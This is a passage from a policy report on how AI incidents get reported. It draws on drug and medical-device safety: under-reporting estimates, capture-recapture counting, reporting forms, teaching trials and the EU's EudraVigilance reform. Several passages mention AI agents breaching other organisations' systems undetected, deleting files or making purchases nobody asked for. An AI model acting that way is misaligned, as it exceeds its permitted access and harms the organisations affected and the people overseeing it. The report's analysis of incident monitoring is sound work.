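The January breach went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company was looking for such cases by the end of that period. Preparing evidence for an outsider revealed it, much as the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to the Australian ones. Requiring companies to keep and search logs, or to let outside evaluators examine them, would probably reveal more incidents of this kind than any change to where companies file reports. Smaller developers may not be able to afford such a large search, so their records may look cleaner than Anthropic's only because they have looked less.

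### Collections built from the news

The four incidents attracted an unusual amount of attention. For a broader picture, researchers often use the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit. Anyone can submit an entry, and editors decide what to include. By 19 September 2026, its numbering had reached incident 1,697 and report 7,977. Because these are identification numbers, they give only a rough ratio of nearly five reports per incident. The database files all coverage of an event under one incident number, which solves much of the duplicate problem that a government portal would face.

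Most of the material comes from the press. Of five entries on its front page in September, four cited news outlets and one cited a prosecutor's press release. They included reports of an AI scribe that wrongly recorded that a patient used psychedelic mushrooms, a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and two police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track people they knew. None resembled the breakouts that lawmakers focused on that summer.

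The date of an entry is a poor guide to when the event occurred. An entry from 16 September 2026 cites a news story from October 2022. Another concerns a knife attack on three children in Zurich in October 2024, which the editors could link to ChatGPT once the indictment described how the attacker had prepared. A rise in new entries could therefore reflect more court activity or faster work by the editors rather than more incidents.

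The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates a similar approach. Software collects news articles from around the world, groups those that appear to describe the same event, and classifies the event as an incident or a hazard. It can process far more articles than human editors, but with less checking of each one. The number of events it records depends partly on how much journalists write about AI, which has increased as the technology has grown.

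Because both collections depend on published accounts, merging them would produce many duplicates and few new events. Neither could have contained the Philadelphia tip before Anthropic disclosed it. They are also likely to miss a wrongly refused loan or an error in a company's accounts, unless the person affected realises that AI was involved and interests a journalist. But they capture some harms that official channels would miss. In the United States, for example, regulators generally don't treat an AI scribe that only drafts notes as a medical device, so its errors would not normally enter the official device database.

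### What happened when reporting became compulsory

In the United States, mandatory incident reporting has existed longer for automated vehicles than for any other form of AI. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system had been running at any point in the previous 30 seconds. The order covered both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises.

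The regulator published its first figures in June 2022, covering about ten and a half months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving driverless systems. Tesla reported 273 of the 392 (70%), Honda 90 and Subaru 10.

These figures do not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, so it can learn of a crash that another manufacturer would hear about only if a customer complained. Tesla also had many more cars with such systems in use than some rivals. The regulator warned that the figures were not adjusted for the number of vehicles on the road or the distance they had travelled.

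The same problem would arise with AI agents. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can search the logs, while one that releases models for download cannot. If both filed honestly through the same portal, the first would appear to have far more incidents. Publishing totals by company without usage figures would in effect penalize developers for monitoring their systems well.

The order also led to duplicate reports, because the company that built a driving system and the company that operated the car could both have to report the same crash, and each could later file updates. The published data therefore contain more reports than crashes, and analysts have to match reports by a shared incident number before counting crashes. Duplicates can be useful, since the second company may know something the first does not. The regulator could manage them because a crash has a definite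 time and place. An AI agent's actions may extend over several weeks and several companies' systems, which would make two reports of them harder to match.

In June 2025 the regulator gave companies five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only qualifying consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, and of minor driverless crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage. A fall in reports after that date could mean safer cars or a higher reporting threshold. It would be similarly hard to tell whether a merged AI portal raised reporting if a government changed its thresholds when it opened the portal.

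Medical device reporting has a different weakness, which is that hardly any of the reports have concerned AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million device reports a year. It keeps the compulsory reports from manufacturers and hospitals in one database, to which doctors and patients can add their own. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) counts 943 reports for a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023, an average of little more than one per device over 14 years. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports, and most of the devices had none.

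This lack of reports is hard to interpret. Some of the devices may be very safe, and others may be little used. But a doctor may also blame a missed tumour on a difficult scan rather than on the tool, particularly if a human colleague missed it too. The reports that did arrive often lacked basic information. Babic and colleagues also argue that the system suits devices that break down in recognisable ways, whereas an AI model can lose accuracy gradually because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. No single patient's case may reveal this decline, so people have no obvious occasion to report it on a form designed for individual events.

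The FDA's database is already central and backed by a legal duty to report, and in principle it has the features that many proposals for an AI portal seek. Its record on AI suggests that these features are not enough if users cannot tell that a device has failed.

### Starting with security

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had expected companies and governments to build their own incident collections and share the results. By June 2026 this had largely not happened, and *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives legal liability as the main reason. A company that keeps a frank record of the harm its AI has caused may have to hand it to people who are suing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Instead of incident records, many companies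 collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but do not describe it as harm.

McGregor thinks governments hesitate for a related reason. Evidence of harm can expose powerful companies to lawsuits, so they are likely to resist its collection. Security data is less contentious, because governments have spent decades coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities and companies generally accept that sharing them is useful. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label the data clearly as such, and broaden the collection once they have the staff and experience. A bill introduced in Congress that month, H.R. 9333, takes a compatible approach by defining the main terms and starting with voluntary reports.

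A security portal would be the easiest kind of AI portal to build, and three of the four incidents above would fit it because they involved access to other organisations' systems. But it would leave out much of what people now report. Philadelphia's false tip, the scribe's error, the sexual images and the use of ChatGPT to plan an attack did not involve a break-in. If a government called a security portal its national channel for AI incidents, people affected by such events would find that the form did not fit what had happened to them.

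## How can anyone tell how much goes unreported?

The number of reports can rise because more incidents happen or because people report a larger share of them. To tell which, researchers need to estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody reported.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares reported incidents with estimates of how many conversations involved a chatbot encouraging an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The paper estimates that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds. Conversations in which users sought help with these problems rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that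 went badly fell from 60% to 33%, though someone who saw only the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell.

### Why reports increase

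A count of reports can rise because people look harder, even if there is no more harm or use than before. A Dutch children's hospital used to send the national drug safety centre seven to nine reports a year. According to *Quality of Active versus Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, it sent 51 in the first year after it began looking for drug reactions and had a support team fill in the forms.

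A wider legal duty to report has a similar effect. In Germany, drug reaction reports rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, think the most likely cause is an EU rule that made drug companies pass on reports of non-serious reactions as well. The rate for serious reactions hardly changed.

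Duplicate reports also inflate the count. A patient may report a reaction both to the FDA and to the manufacturer, which must then forward it to the FDA. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) removed the duplicates from the FDA's drug reaction database, which reduced the count from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million.

### Searching for the missing reports

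Drug safety researchers estimate under-reporting by finding reactions another way and checking how many had been reported. *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) used prescription records to identify every patient in England who had received one of ten new drugs. Researchers sent each prescribing doctor a questionnaire. The doctors described 3,045 suspected reactions and said they had reported 275 of them (9%), although official policy was to report every suspected reaction to a new drug, however minor. They had reported 32% of the serious reactions missing from the product information, but only 11% of the serious reactions listed there.

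Other researchers review patients' charts. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,641 stays at a French hospital and found 460 in which a drug had injured the patient's kidneys. The national drug reaction database had only 67 such cases from the hospital, even though French law requires health professionals to report them. The database also gave a distorted picture of the causes. Antibiotics were the most common suspects in the reports, but diuretics were the most common in the hospital's records. Doctors already expect diuretics to affect the kidneys, which may be why they seldom report it.

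A third method is intensive monitoring, in which staff follow a defined group of patients and check each one for reactions. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, another French study of kidney injuries, found that intensive monitoring identified 75% of the estimated cases, while the national database contained 6.1%.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined the results of 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of under-reporting. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found had gone unreported. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Rates did not differ significantly between general practice and hospital studies.

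Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, though not in every setting. In five of the ten general practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In another 19 studies, each of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

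The 94% figure is easy to misuse. It is the median of studies that Hazell and Shakir pooled regardless of method or setting, so it doesn't describe any one reporting system. Intensive searches also miss some reactions, which would make the true under-reporting rate higher, but counting trivial reactions that nobody was expected to report would make the estimate too high. The figure is also old, and Dubrall and colleagues argue that most such studies are out of date because reporting duties have changed and patients now send in many more reports.

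The range matters more than the median when estimating the number of events from the number of reports. A hundred reports represent about 560 events if 82% go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do. Individual channels vary even more widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, and an Australian hospital that reported 72% of its severe skin reactions. An AI regulator would therefore have to measure its own rate rather than use the 94% figure. It could, for example, ask a random sample of organisations that use a particular AI agent what had gone wrong and what they had reported.

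### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

When a thorough search is impossible, researchers can compare two incomplete lists. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from zoology. Zoologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that people have reported 60 AI incidents to a regulator (list A) and 40 to a consumer agency (list B), and that 12 incidents are on both lists. The regulator heard about 12 of the agency's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it was equally likely to hear about all other incidents, its 60 incidents are 30% of the total, which must be 200:

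estimated total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) ÷ incidents on both = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The lists hold 88 distinct incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so 112 of the 200 went unreported. The regulator heard about 60 of the 200, so its own under-reporting rate is 70%.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is often small. If three more incidents had happened to reach both lists, the estimate would have been 160. Researchers often use Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. Here it gives 191. Rolland and colleagues applied it to the kidney injuries they studied. The hospital's records had 460 cases, the drug reaction database had 67, and 59 were in both. The estimated total was 521, so doctors had reported about 13%.

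Matching errors also affect the estimate. If officials recognised only eight of the 12 shared incidents, because people had described the other four differently in each list, they would calculate a total of 300. Both lists must use the same definition of an incident and cover the same place and period.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely to be on the other. In practice, the same incidents often reach both. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where a doctor examining someone killed at work has probably heard that the police and labour inspectors are involved, and so records the death as work-related. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

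Differences in severity can have the same effect even if nobody passes information on. Suppose 50 of the 200 incidents are major and 150 are minor. The regulator hears about 60% of the major incidents (30) and 20% of the minor ones (30). The agency hears about 50% of the major incidents (25) and 10% of the minor ones (15). The lists still hold 60 and 40 incidents, but they now share 15 major and three minor ones. The formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 18, or about 133, so the regulator would think it had heard about 45% of incidents when the true figure was 30%. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals in this example, 50 major and 150 minor incidents.

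The estimate can also be too high. This happens if people who complain to the agency see no point in telling the regulator too, which makes the overlap between the two lists too small. Two lists alone aren't enough to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three, but found only one study that had done so.

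Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's news monitor would be a poor way to estimate how many incidents go unreported, because both are likely to include incidents that attract journalists and miss those that don't. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says that such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. No comparison of two lists can account for incidents that had no chance of reaching either one, such as an unnoticed break-in by an AI agent.

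### How a merger removes the check

Suppose a government replaces the regulator's and the agency's channels with one portal, and everyone keeps reporting as before. The old channels' totals added up to 100 reports, but if the portal removes duplicates, it will show 88. Reporting would appear to have fallen by 12%, even though people were still reporting the same incidents.

With only one list, officials could also no longer calculate the overlap, so they could not estimate the total of 200 or tell whether the portal's share of it was rising.

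Portal staff could keep part of the check by recording who sent each report and linking duplicates instead of deleting them. Developer reports and user reports could then serve as the two lists to compare. But if staff asked the developer about every user's complaint, and the developer filed a report in response, the lists would no longer be independent.

### Measuring quality

A merger could also change how useful each report is. Four measures cover most of what an authority needs to know.

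| Measure | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of the information needed for assessment that the report contains | Score every report against a fixed list of items |
| Timeliness | Time from the event to the report | Record separately the time before and after the reporter learned of the event |
| Accuracy | Whether the report matches what happened | Compare a sample of reports with logs or the findings of investigations |
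| Duplicates | Share of reports that repeat an event already reported | Match reports by date, system and harm, then have staff check a sample |

Drug safety has a widely used measure of completeness. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, describe how the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden scores reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of drug reactions. Each report starts with a score of 1 and loses a percentage of its remaining score for each missing item:

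- 50% for the time between taking the drug and the reaction
- 30% each for the patient's age, the patient's sex, the reason for the treatment and the outcome
- 10% each for the dose, the country, the reporter's occupation, the type of report and free-text comments

A report that lacks only the time and the patient's age scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and one that lacks everything scores 0.07. Because the penalties multiply, one missing essential item can greatly lower the score of an otherwise complete report. Bergvall and colleagues call a report "well-documented" if it scores above 0.8, so it must have all five of the most important items and lack at most two of the others.

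Of 3.3 million reports that VigiBase received between January 2007 and January 2012, only 13% were well documented, and the median score was 0.41. The well-documented share was 24% for doctors and 4% for consumers, but more than 60% for consumers in Denmark, which had an easy online form focused on the key facts. Consumers can therefore file well-documented reports. Scores have improved only slightly since then. Panajotovikj and Mestres found an average of 0.35 for reports from before 2015 and 0.38 for later ones, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines.

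A vigiGrade score can change for reasons unrelated to the reporters. The average for American reports fell from 0.45 to 0.30 in 2011 because the FDA's files began recording the unit of age in the wrong format, so VigiBase treated every patient's age as missing. A new AI portal could cause a similar drop if it transferred old reports badly. The score also leaves out facts that appear only in the free text, and it does not measure whether the answers are true.

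The measures can conflict. The share of well-documented reports in VigiBase has fallen from about 25% around 1980 to 13%, and Bergvall and colleagues ask whether 15-day deadlines contributed by favouring speed over detail. A falling share can also hide an improvement. If a portal raised the number of reports from 100 to 200 while the well-documented share fell from 40% to 25%, the authority would have 50 well-documented reports instead of 40.

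Duplicate reports are hard to find. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, tested the Uppsala centre's newest software on drug reports. It found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on which country's data they used, and only 54% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* describes an earlier analysis in which only about half of the reports were complete enough to check for duplicates.

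### A study that could test a merger

The most convincing test would introduce the portal at different times in different places. Suppose a country has 12 regions, each with two existing channels. Officials draw lots to choose three regions that switch to the portal immediately, then three more every six months. The regions still waiting would show how much reporting would have changed anyway, for example because a widely publicised breach had made everyone more alert.

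Legal duties and thresholds would have to stay the same throughout such a study, so EU countries should not open a portal for it in December 2027, when the first high-risk systems become subject to reporting.

Throughout the study, a separate team would look for incidents without relying on reports. It might review random samples of agent logs, hospital records and customer complaints, putting the same effort into every region before and after the switch. It would check how many of the incidents it found had also reached an official channel. Its questions would prompt potential reporters to report, so it would have to keep its findings from them until their deadlines had passed, unless someone was in danger.

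Suppose that 10% of the incidents this team found had been reported at the start, and that a year later the figure is 18% in regions with the portal and 13% in regions without it. Reporting rose by eight percentage points where the portal opened and by three elsewhere, so the best estimate of the portal's effect is five points.

Analysts would use the same rule to remove duplicate reports from before and after the switch, including reports of the same event to both old channels. They would score completeness on items that appear on both the old and new forms, and check a sample of reports for accuracy.

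The main obstacle is the number of incidents required. Even a simple before-and-after study would need nearly 700 independently discovered incidents in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reporting rate from 10% to 15% at the usual level of statistical significance. A comparison between regions would need more. Serious AI incidents are too rare for this, so the study would have to rely mostly on lesser events, such as agents deleting files or making purchases nobody asked for. A portal might bring in many more reports of those events but have little effect on the reporting of serious incidents, which companies' lawyers are more likely to review before anyone files a report.

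## Why do health workers leave drug reactions unreported, and what makes them report?

Drug safety researchers have spent decades asking doctors, nurses and pharmacists why they don't report drug reactions. The two most common answers are that they didn't know what to report or how, and that they never got round to it. A better reporting form mainly helps those who never got round to it.

### Inman's reasons

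In 1976 William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, proposed a list of attitudes, nicknamed the "seven deadly sins", that keep doctors from reporting drug reactions. Other researchers have since lengthened the list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used the longer list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries. Most were surveys, published between 2007 and 2021.

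| Reason | What the health worker thinks | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents | Would a better form help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know what to report, or how" | 86% | 38% | Only once they open it |
| Lethargy | "I have no time", or "I forgot" | 85% | 33% | Yes, if it is quicker |
| Complacency | "Drugs on the market are known to be safe" | 46% | 29% | No |
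| Diffidence | "I'd look foolish reporting a mere suspicion" | 45% | 27% | A little, if it asks for suspicions |
| Insecurity | "Nobody can tell if the drug was to blame" | 34% | 34% | A little, for the same reason |
| No form | "I didn't have one to hand" | 34% | 37% | Yes |
| Legal fears | "I could end up in a lawsuit" | 29% | 20% | No |
| Indifference | "One case adds nothing to medical knowledge" | 28% | 24% | No |
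| Payment | "I should be paid for this" | 22% | 22% | No |
| Missing information | "I don't know enough about the patient" | 20% | 23% | Yes, if it draws on the patient's record |
| Obligation | "It isn't my job" | 18% | 21% | No |
| No feedback | "I never heard back last time" | 9% | 29% | No, but a reply would |

The reasons rank differently in the two columns, partly because the surveys did not all ask the same questions. Only six studies found that a lack of feedback discouraged people from reporting, but in those studies an average of 29% of respondents mentioned it. Not having a form came up in only a third of the studies, but where it did, respondents cited it almost as often as ignorance. The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could give several reasons.

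The findings are largely similar to those of the same research group's 2009 review of 45 earlier studies. Complacency appeared in about the same share of studies in both reviews, but the share that mentioned payment doubled from 11% to 22%. In both reviews, attitudes and knowledge mattered far more than personal characteristics such as age or sex.

The reasons people give in a survey may not be what stops them from reporting. A busy doctor may find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit a fear of looking foolish. Only three of the 65 studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Portuguese Health Professional* (2005), Herdeiro notes that most earlier studies that looked for a link between Inman's attitudes and reporting found none, and the rest found a link for only one to three of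 the attitudes.

### One form for drugs and devices

In 1993 the FDA tried to address several of these reasons by merging its forms. Health professionals had used separate forms for drug reactions, device reactions and quality problems with either, and had to send drug and device reports to different addresses. Kessler (1993), then head of the FDA, argued in *Introducing MEDWatch* that this arrangement "may discourage even the most conscientious professionals". The FDA replaced it with a one-page form and a single mailing address, though vaccine reports kept their own system.

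The new form's instructions addressed diffidence and insecurity by telling people to report even if they did not have all the details or were not certain that the product had caused the event. But the FDA wanted reports only of serious events. Kessler thought that reporting every reaction would be impractical for doctors and of little use to the agency.

A merged form can also help when the reporter blames the wrong product. When some patients had life-threatening allergic reactions during barium enemas, their doctors suspected the barium sulphate and reported it to the FDA's drug centre, but the cause was latex on the tip of the device. Kessler thought the new form, which asked about any drugs and devices used together, might have led investigators to the latex sooner. A company whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier may likewise not know whether the fault lay in the model, the software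 built around it or the company's own accounts system.

Kessler wrote the article at the launch, so it cannot show whether the merged form brought in more reports. Later studies have tested other ways to increase reporting, including teaching, easier forms and payment.

### An hour of teaching

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) tested whether a single one-hour educational visit could improve doctors' reporting of adverse drug reactions in northern Portugal. The researchers divided all the region's public health service doctors into 15 clusters by area and randomly assigned four clusters, with 1,388 doctors, to receive the visit between March and July 2004. The 5,063 doctors in the other 11 clusters received no visit. The visits addressed the gaps in knowledge and the attitudes that the team had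 linked to under-reporting in an earlier study.

Before the visits, the first group had reported 7.6 reactions a year per 1,000 doctors, and the second group 11.3. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the visits added about 90 reports a year per 1,000 doctors, roughly a tenfold increase (95% confidence interval about fourfold to 28-fold). Reporting by the other doctors did not increase significantly. The effect was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for 12 months.

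Because reporting had been so rare, even a tenfold increase meant only one extra report a year for every 11 doctors.

After the visits, doctors sent in more reports of every kind, but the mix changed. The figures below compare these doctors' earlier reports with the extra ones the visits produced.

| Type of report | Share of earlier reports | Share of extra reports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reaction | 57% | 33% |
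| Drug definitely or probably the cause | 71% | 72% |
| Reaction missing from the product information | 21% | 31% |
| Newly marketed drug | 49% | 47% |

The visits brought in many milder reactions, but also a larger share of unexpected ones, and the evidence that the drug caused the reaction was no weaker. These comparisons are rough, because the visited doctors had been sending in only about ten reports a year. The extra mild cases mean more work for an authority that reads every report. But Herdeiro notes that the main purpose of voluntary reporting is to detect rare or unexpected reactions quickly, and by that standard the quality of the reports improved.

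Other trials found smaller effects. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, combined this trial with three others from Portugal and one from Spain. All five tested some form of teaching, along with a reminder card and a report form. Together they suggest that teaching triples the number of reports (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9 times). Reports of serious reactions also roughly tripled, and those of unexpected reactions rose almost fivefold.

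Shalviri and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because results varied so much between trials. The trials are also not fully independent, since Herdeiro worked on at least four of them and one reused the participants of another. In the median study of under-reporting, 6% of reactions were reported. Even if teaching tripled that rate, 82% would still go unreported.

### How quickly the effect fades

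A later Portuguese trial, described in *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal*, offered 364 pharmacists teaching by telephone or in workshops in 2007. The comparison group had 1,103 pharmacists. Reporting rose 3.2-fold, but the effect lasted no more than four months.

An Israeli campaign had a larger effect, which also faded. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, researchers randomly chose one of three medical centres for a programme of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders. During the campaign, the odds of reporting were 74 times higher there than in the other two centres, but the gap then narrowed. Because only one centre ran the campaign, an unusually keen manager or a troublesome new drug there could explain part of the difference.

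Repeating the training may not restore its effect. When the Portuguese team offered workshops again in 2007, staff at most of the institutions were less receptive because they already knew the subject. García-Abeijon and colleagues still recommend regular teaching, but suggest that it include new information as well as reinforce the old.

### Making the form easier to reach

Shalviri and colleagues give three estimates of what happens when filing becomes easier, and each is close to a doubling:

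- One trial added questions about drug reactions to the form that hospital doctors used to record a patient's diagnoses and treatment at discharge. Reports rose 2.1-fold.
- Two studies brought the report form closer to the reporter. One put it in prescription pads and a quarterly bulletin, and the other put a link to it in hospitals' computer systems. Together they suggest a 1.95-fold rise after a year.
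- One hospital replaced its online system for reporting medication errors with one that had standard screens and drop-down menus. Reports rose 1.8-fold after a year.

Only the first was a controlled trial, and its doctors may have carried habits from one method to the other when the groups swapped after eight weeks. The other studies had no comparison group, so something else could have caused part of the rise. *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (2020), a review of a decade of research, found that electronic reporting tools had become more common but that most of the studies were of low quality. Randomised trials could provide better evidence. *Effectiveness of the Med Safety mobile application in improving adverse drug reaction* (Kiguba, Mwebaza and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of one in Uganda that would test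 a phone app for reporting.

Less paperwork alone probably would not double reporting, because at least half of the people willing to report would previously have had to fail to file. A question on a discharge form or a link on a patient's record also reminds doctors that they can report, which may matter as much as the minutes it saves. A "report this" button inside an AI product might provide the same reminder, but a portal on a separate government website would not, however short its form.

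None of these studies tested merging several channels into one. They show what happens when reporters can get to a form more easily, which a merger may or may not achieve.

### What each method brings in

*Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Santos and Cruz-Correia, 2016) compares five methods that the drug safety centre for northern Portugal had tried, using the number of reports in the two years before and the two years after each method began.

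| Method | Extra reports | Extra serious | Extra unexpected | Cost per extra report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre staff collect cases from allergy clinics | 321 | 274 | 123 | €1.96 |
| Workshops, 2004 | 265 | 126 | 134 | €20.31 |
| Link in hospital computer systems | 136 | 70 | 3 | €15.59 |
| Telephone calls, 2007 | 48 | 28 | 1 | €41.67 |
| Repeat workshops, 2007 | 42 | −8 | −7 | €123.81 |

The link and the first workshops cost about the same per report, but half of the workshops' extra reports described unexpected reactions, compared with only three of the link's 136. A link saves effort for people who already mean to report, and they may mostly report what they already recognise as a drug reaction. Workshops may also teach people to recognise more reactions. The link reached about 15,000 hospital staff and the workshops only about 900, yet the link produced half as many extra reports.

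The link's effect also faded, although the link stayed in place. The hospitals sent 153 and 120 reports in the two years before the link, then 277 in the first year after it and 132 in the second. More of the increase lasted in the hospitals that had not taken part in any earlier campaign, which sent 47 reports in the year before the link, then 146 and 110 in the two years after. Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the overall trend from the link, the telephone calls or the repeat workshops, so the contrast between the methods is only suggestive.

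With the cheapest method, doctors did little of the reporting themselves. Staff from the centre visited hospital allergy clinics, filled in the forms for suspected cases under the doctor's supervision, and had the doctor sign them. The clinics had sent no reports in the two years before the visits began. Shalviri and colleagues describe a similar approach in which a pharmacist joined ward rounds, interviewed patients and read their charts. Recorded drug events rose 11-fold, from 1.4 to 15.5 per 1,000 patient-days, although this study was not randomised.

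These methods remove lethargy, the lack of a form and much of the uncertainty about what to report. But they find only what happens where the staff go. Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues warn that collecting so many cases from allergy clinics could bias the centre's data. An AI authority that sent staff to hospitals but not to banks would learn a lot about medical AI and little about AI used in lending.

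### Paying for reports

The evidence on payment is weaker. García-Abeijon and colleagues say that financial incentives work, but Shalviri and colleagues, who combined the results of two hospital programmes in Spain and China, consider the evidence too uncertain to tell. Both programmes offered doctors 1% of their salary for reporting. The Spanish hospital also held meetings twice a year and gave out reminder cards. The Chinese hospital fined doctors twice the amount of the incentive if they missed or failed to report a reaction.

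The combined estimate is a fourfold rise in reports after a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a two-thirds fall to a 57-fold rise. For serious reactions, the estimate is a twofold rise, also with a very wide interval. Even a precise estimate would not separate the effect of the money from the effects of the meetings or the fines.

Payment could also encourage people to file weak reports, and nobody knows how often this happens. None of the 15 studies of payment and other measures that Shalviri and colleagues reviewed counted false reports. The research therefore measures the benefit of encouraging reports much better than one of the main drawbacks, the time an authority spends on reports it didn't need.

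### Patients who report for themselves

Patients can report reactions that their doctor dismissed or never heard about. Their reasons for not reporting are similar to health workers' but fewer. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, a review of surveys, groups these reasons into ignorance, complacency, lethargy and others. Ignorance, which included not knowing that patients could report, affected 11% to 73% of respondents, depending on the study. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's responsibility, had an unsupportive doctor, or had heard nothing after an earlier report.

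Lethargy mattered much less. Between 4% and 17% of patients said that reporting took too long, was too much work or had slipped their mind, compared with an average of 33% of health workers. Telling patients that they can report would therefore probably raise their reporting more than an easier form would. According to Rheum-Live's *Poor awareness and confusion hamper patient reporting adverse drug reactions*, an analysis of 21 studies found that patients' most common motive for reporting was to spare others the same reaction, so an appeal for reports could draw on that motive.

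An easier form could improve the quality of patients' reports. These are usually less complete than doctors' reports, but the results from Denmark's simple online form suggest that this may be due more to the form than to the patient.

### Who is the doctor in an AI incident?

The findings about doctors apply best to people and organisations that use AI built by someone else, such as a nurse whose AI scribe records the wrong dose or a bank whose chatbot gives customers false advice. A doctor who reports a drug reaction is also reporting another organisation's product, whereas an AI developer that reports a breach by its own model is in the position of a drug company.

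Drug companies are a closer guide than health workers to how AI developers may behave. In 1993 American manufacturers had to report reactions, while most reporting by health professionals was voluntary. Kessler pointed out that manufacturers depended on health professionals to tell them about reactions. Similarly, a developer that receives few complaints from its customers may have little to report. By 2005, about 90% of American reports came through companies, according to Herdeiro, who also cites evidence that companies sometimes reported late, incompletely or not at all. A shorter form or an hour of teaching would do little to change a company's reasons for delay.

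Most of Inman's reasons also apply to AI users. The nurse may correct the dose and move on because one wrong note seems too trivial to report. A bank employee may assume that the developer already knows about the fault, or worry that their own badly worded question caused it. Such insecurity about the cause may be even more common with AI than with drugs, because the same question can produce a correct answer the second time, leaving the user without evidence of the fault.

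Deployers are likely to have stronger legal fears about reporting than doctors. A doctor is usually not at fault when a patient reacts badly to a correctly prescribed drug. But a bank chooses its chatbot's instructions and how closely to supervise it, so the bank may be partly to blame when the chatbot causes harm, and its report could become evidence against it. Legal protection might remove that risk, but a reporting form cannot.

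The Portuguese researchers also knew where every public health service doctor in a region worked, and could assign each of them to a group. No authority has a similar list of people who use AI agents. An AI authority could still reach the organisations where many of them work, and offer teaching to hospital safety officers, bank compliance teams and IT security staff, who already handle other kinds of report. For everyone else, it would have to rely on publicity and on links inside the products.

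An AI authority that doubled its reports by adding a link would also find it harder to tell whether it was learning of new dangers or, like the Portuguese centre, mostly receiving more reports of familiar ones. Drug safety centres can check a reaction against the product information to see whether it is unexpected, but many AI products have no comparable list of known failures.

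## What changed when Europe sent all drug reaction reports to one database?

The closest precedent for merging AI reporting duties is the EU's reform of EudraVigilance, its database of suspected drug reactions. On 22 November 2017 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the database, became the only body to which drug companies had to send their reports. Reports from the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) almost doubled in the first full year, mostly because a wider legal duty to report took effect on the same day.

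### One filing for companies, the old channels for everyone else

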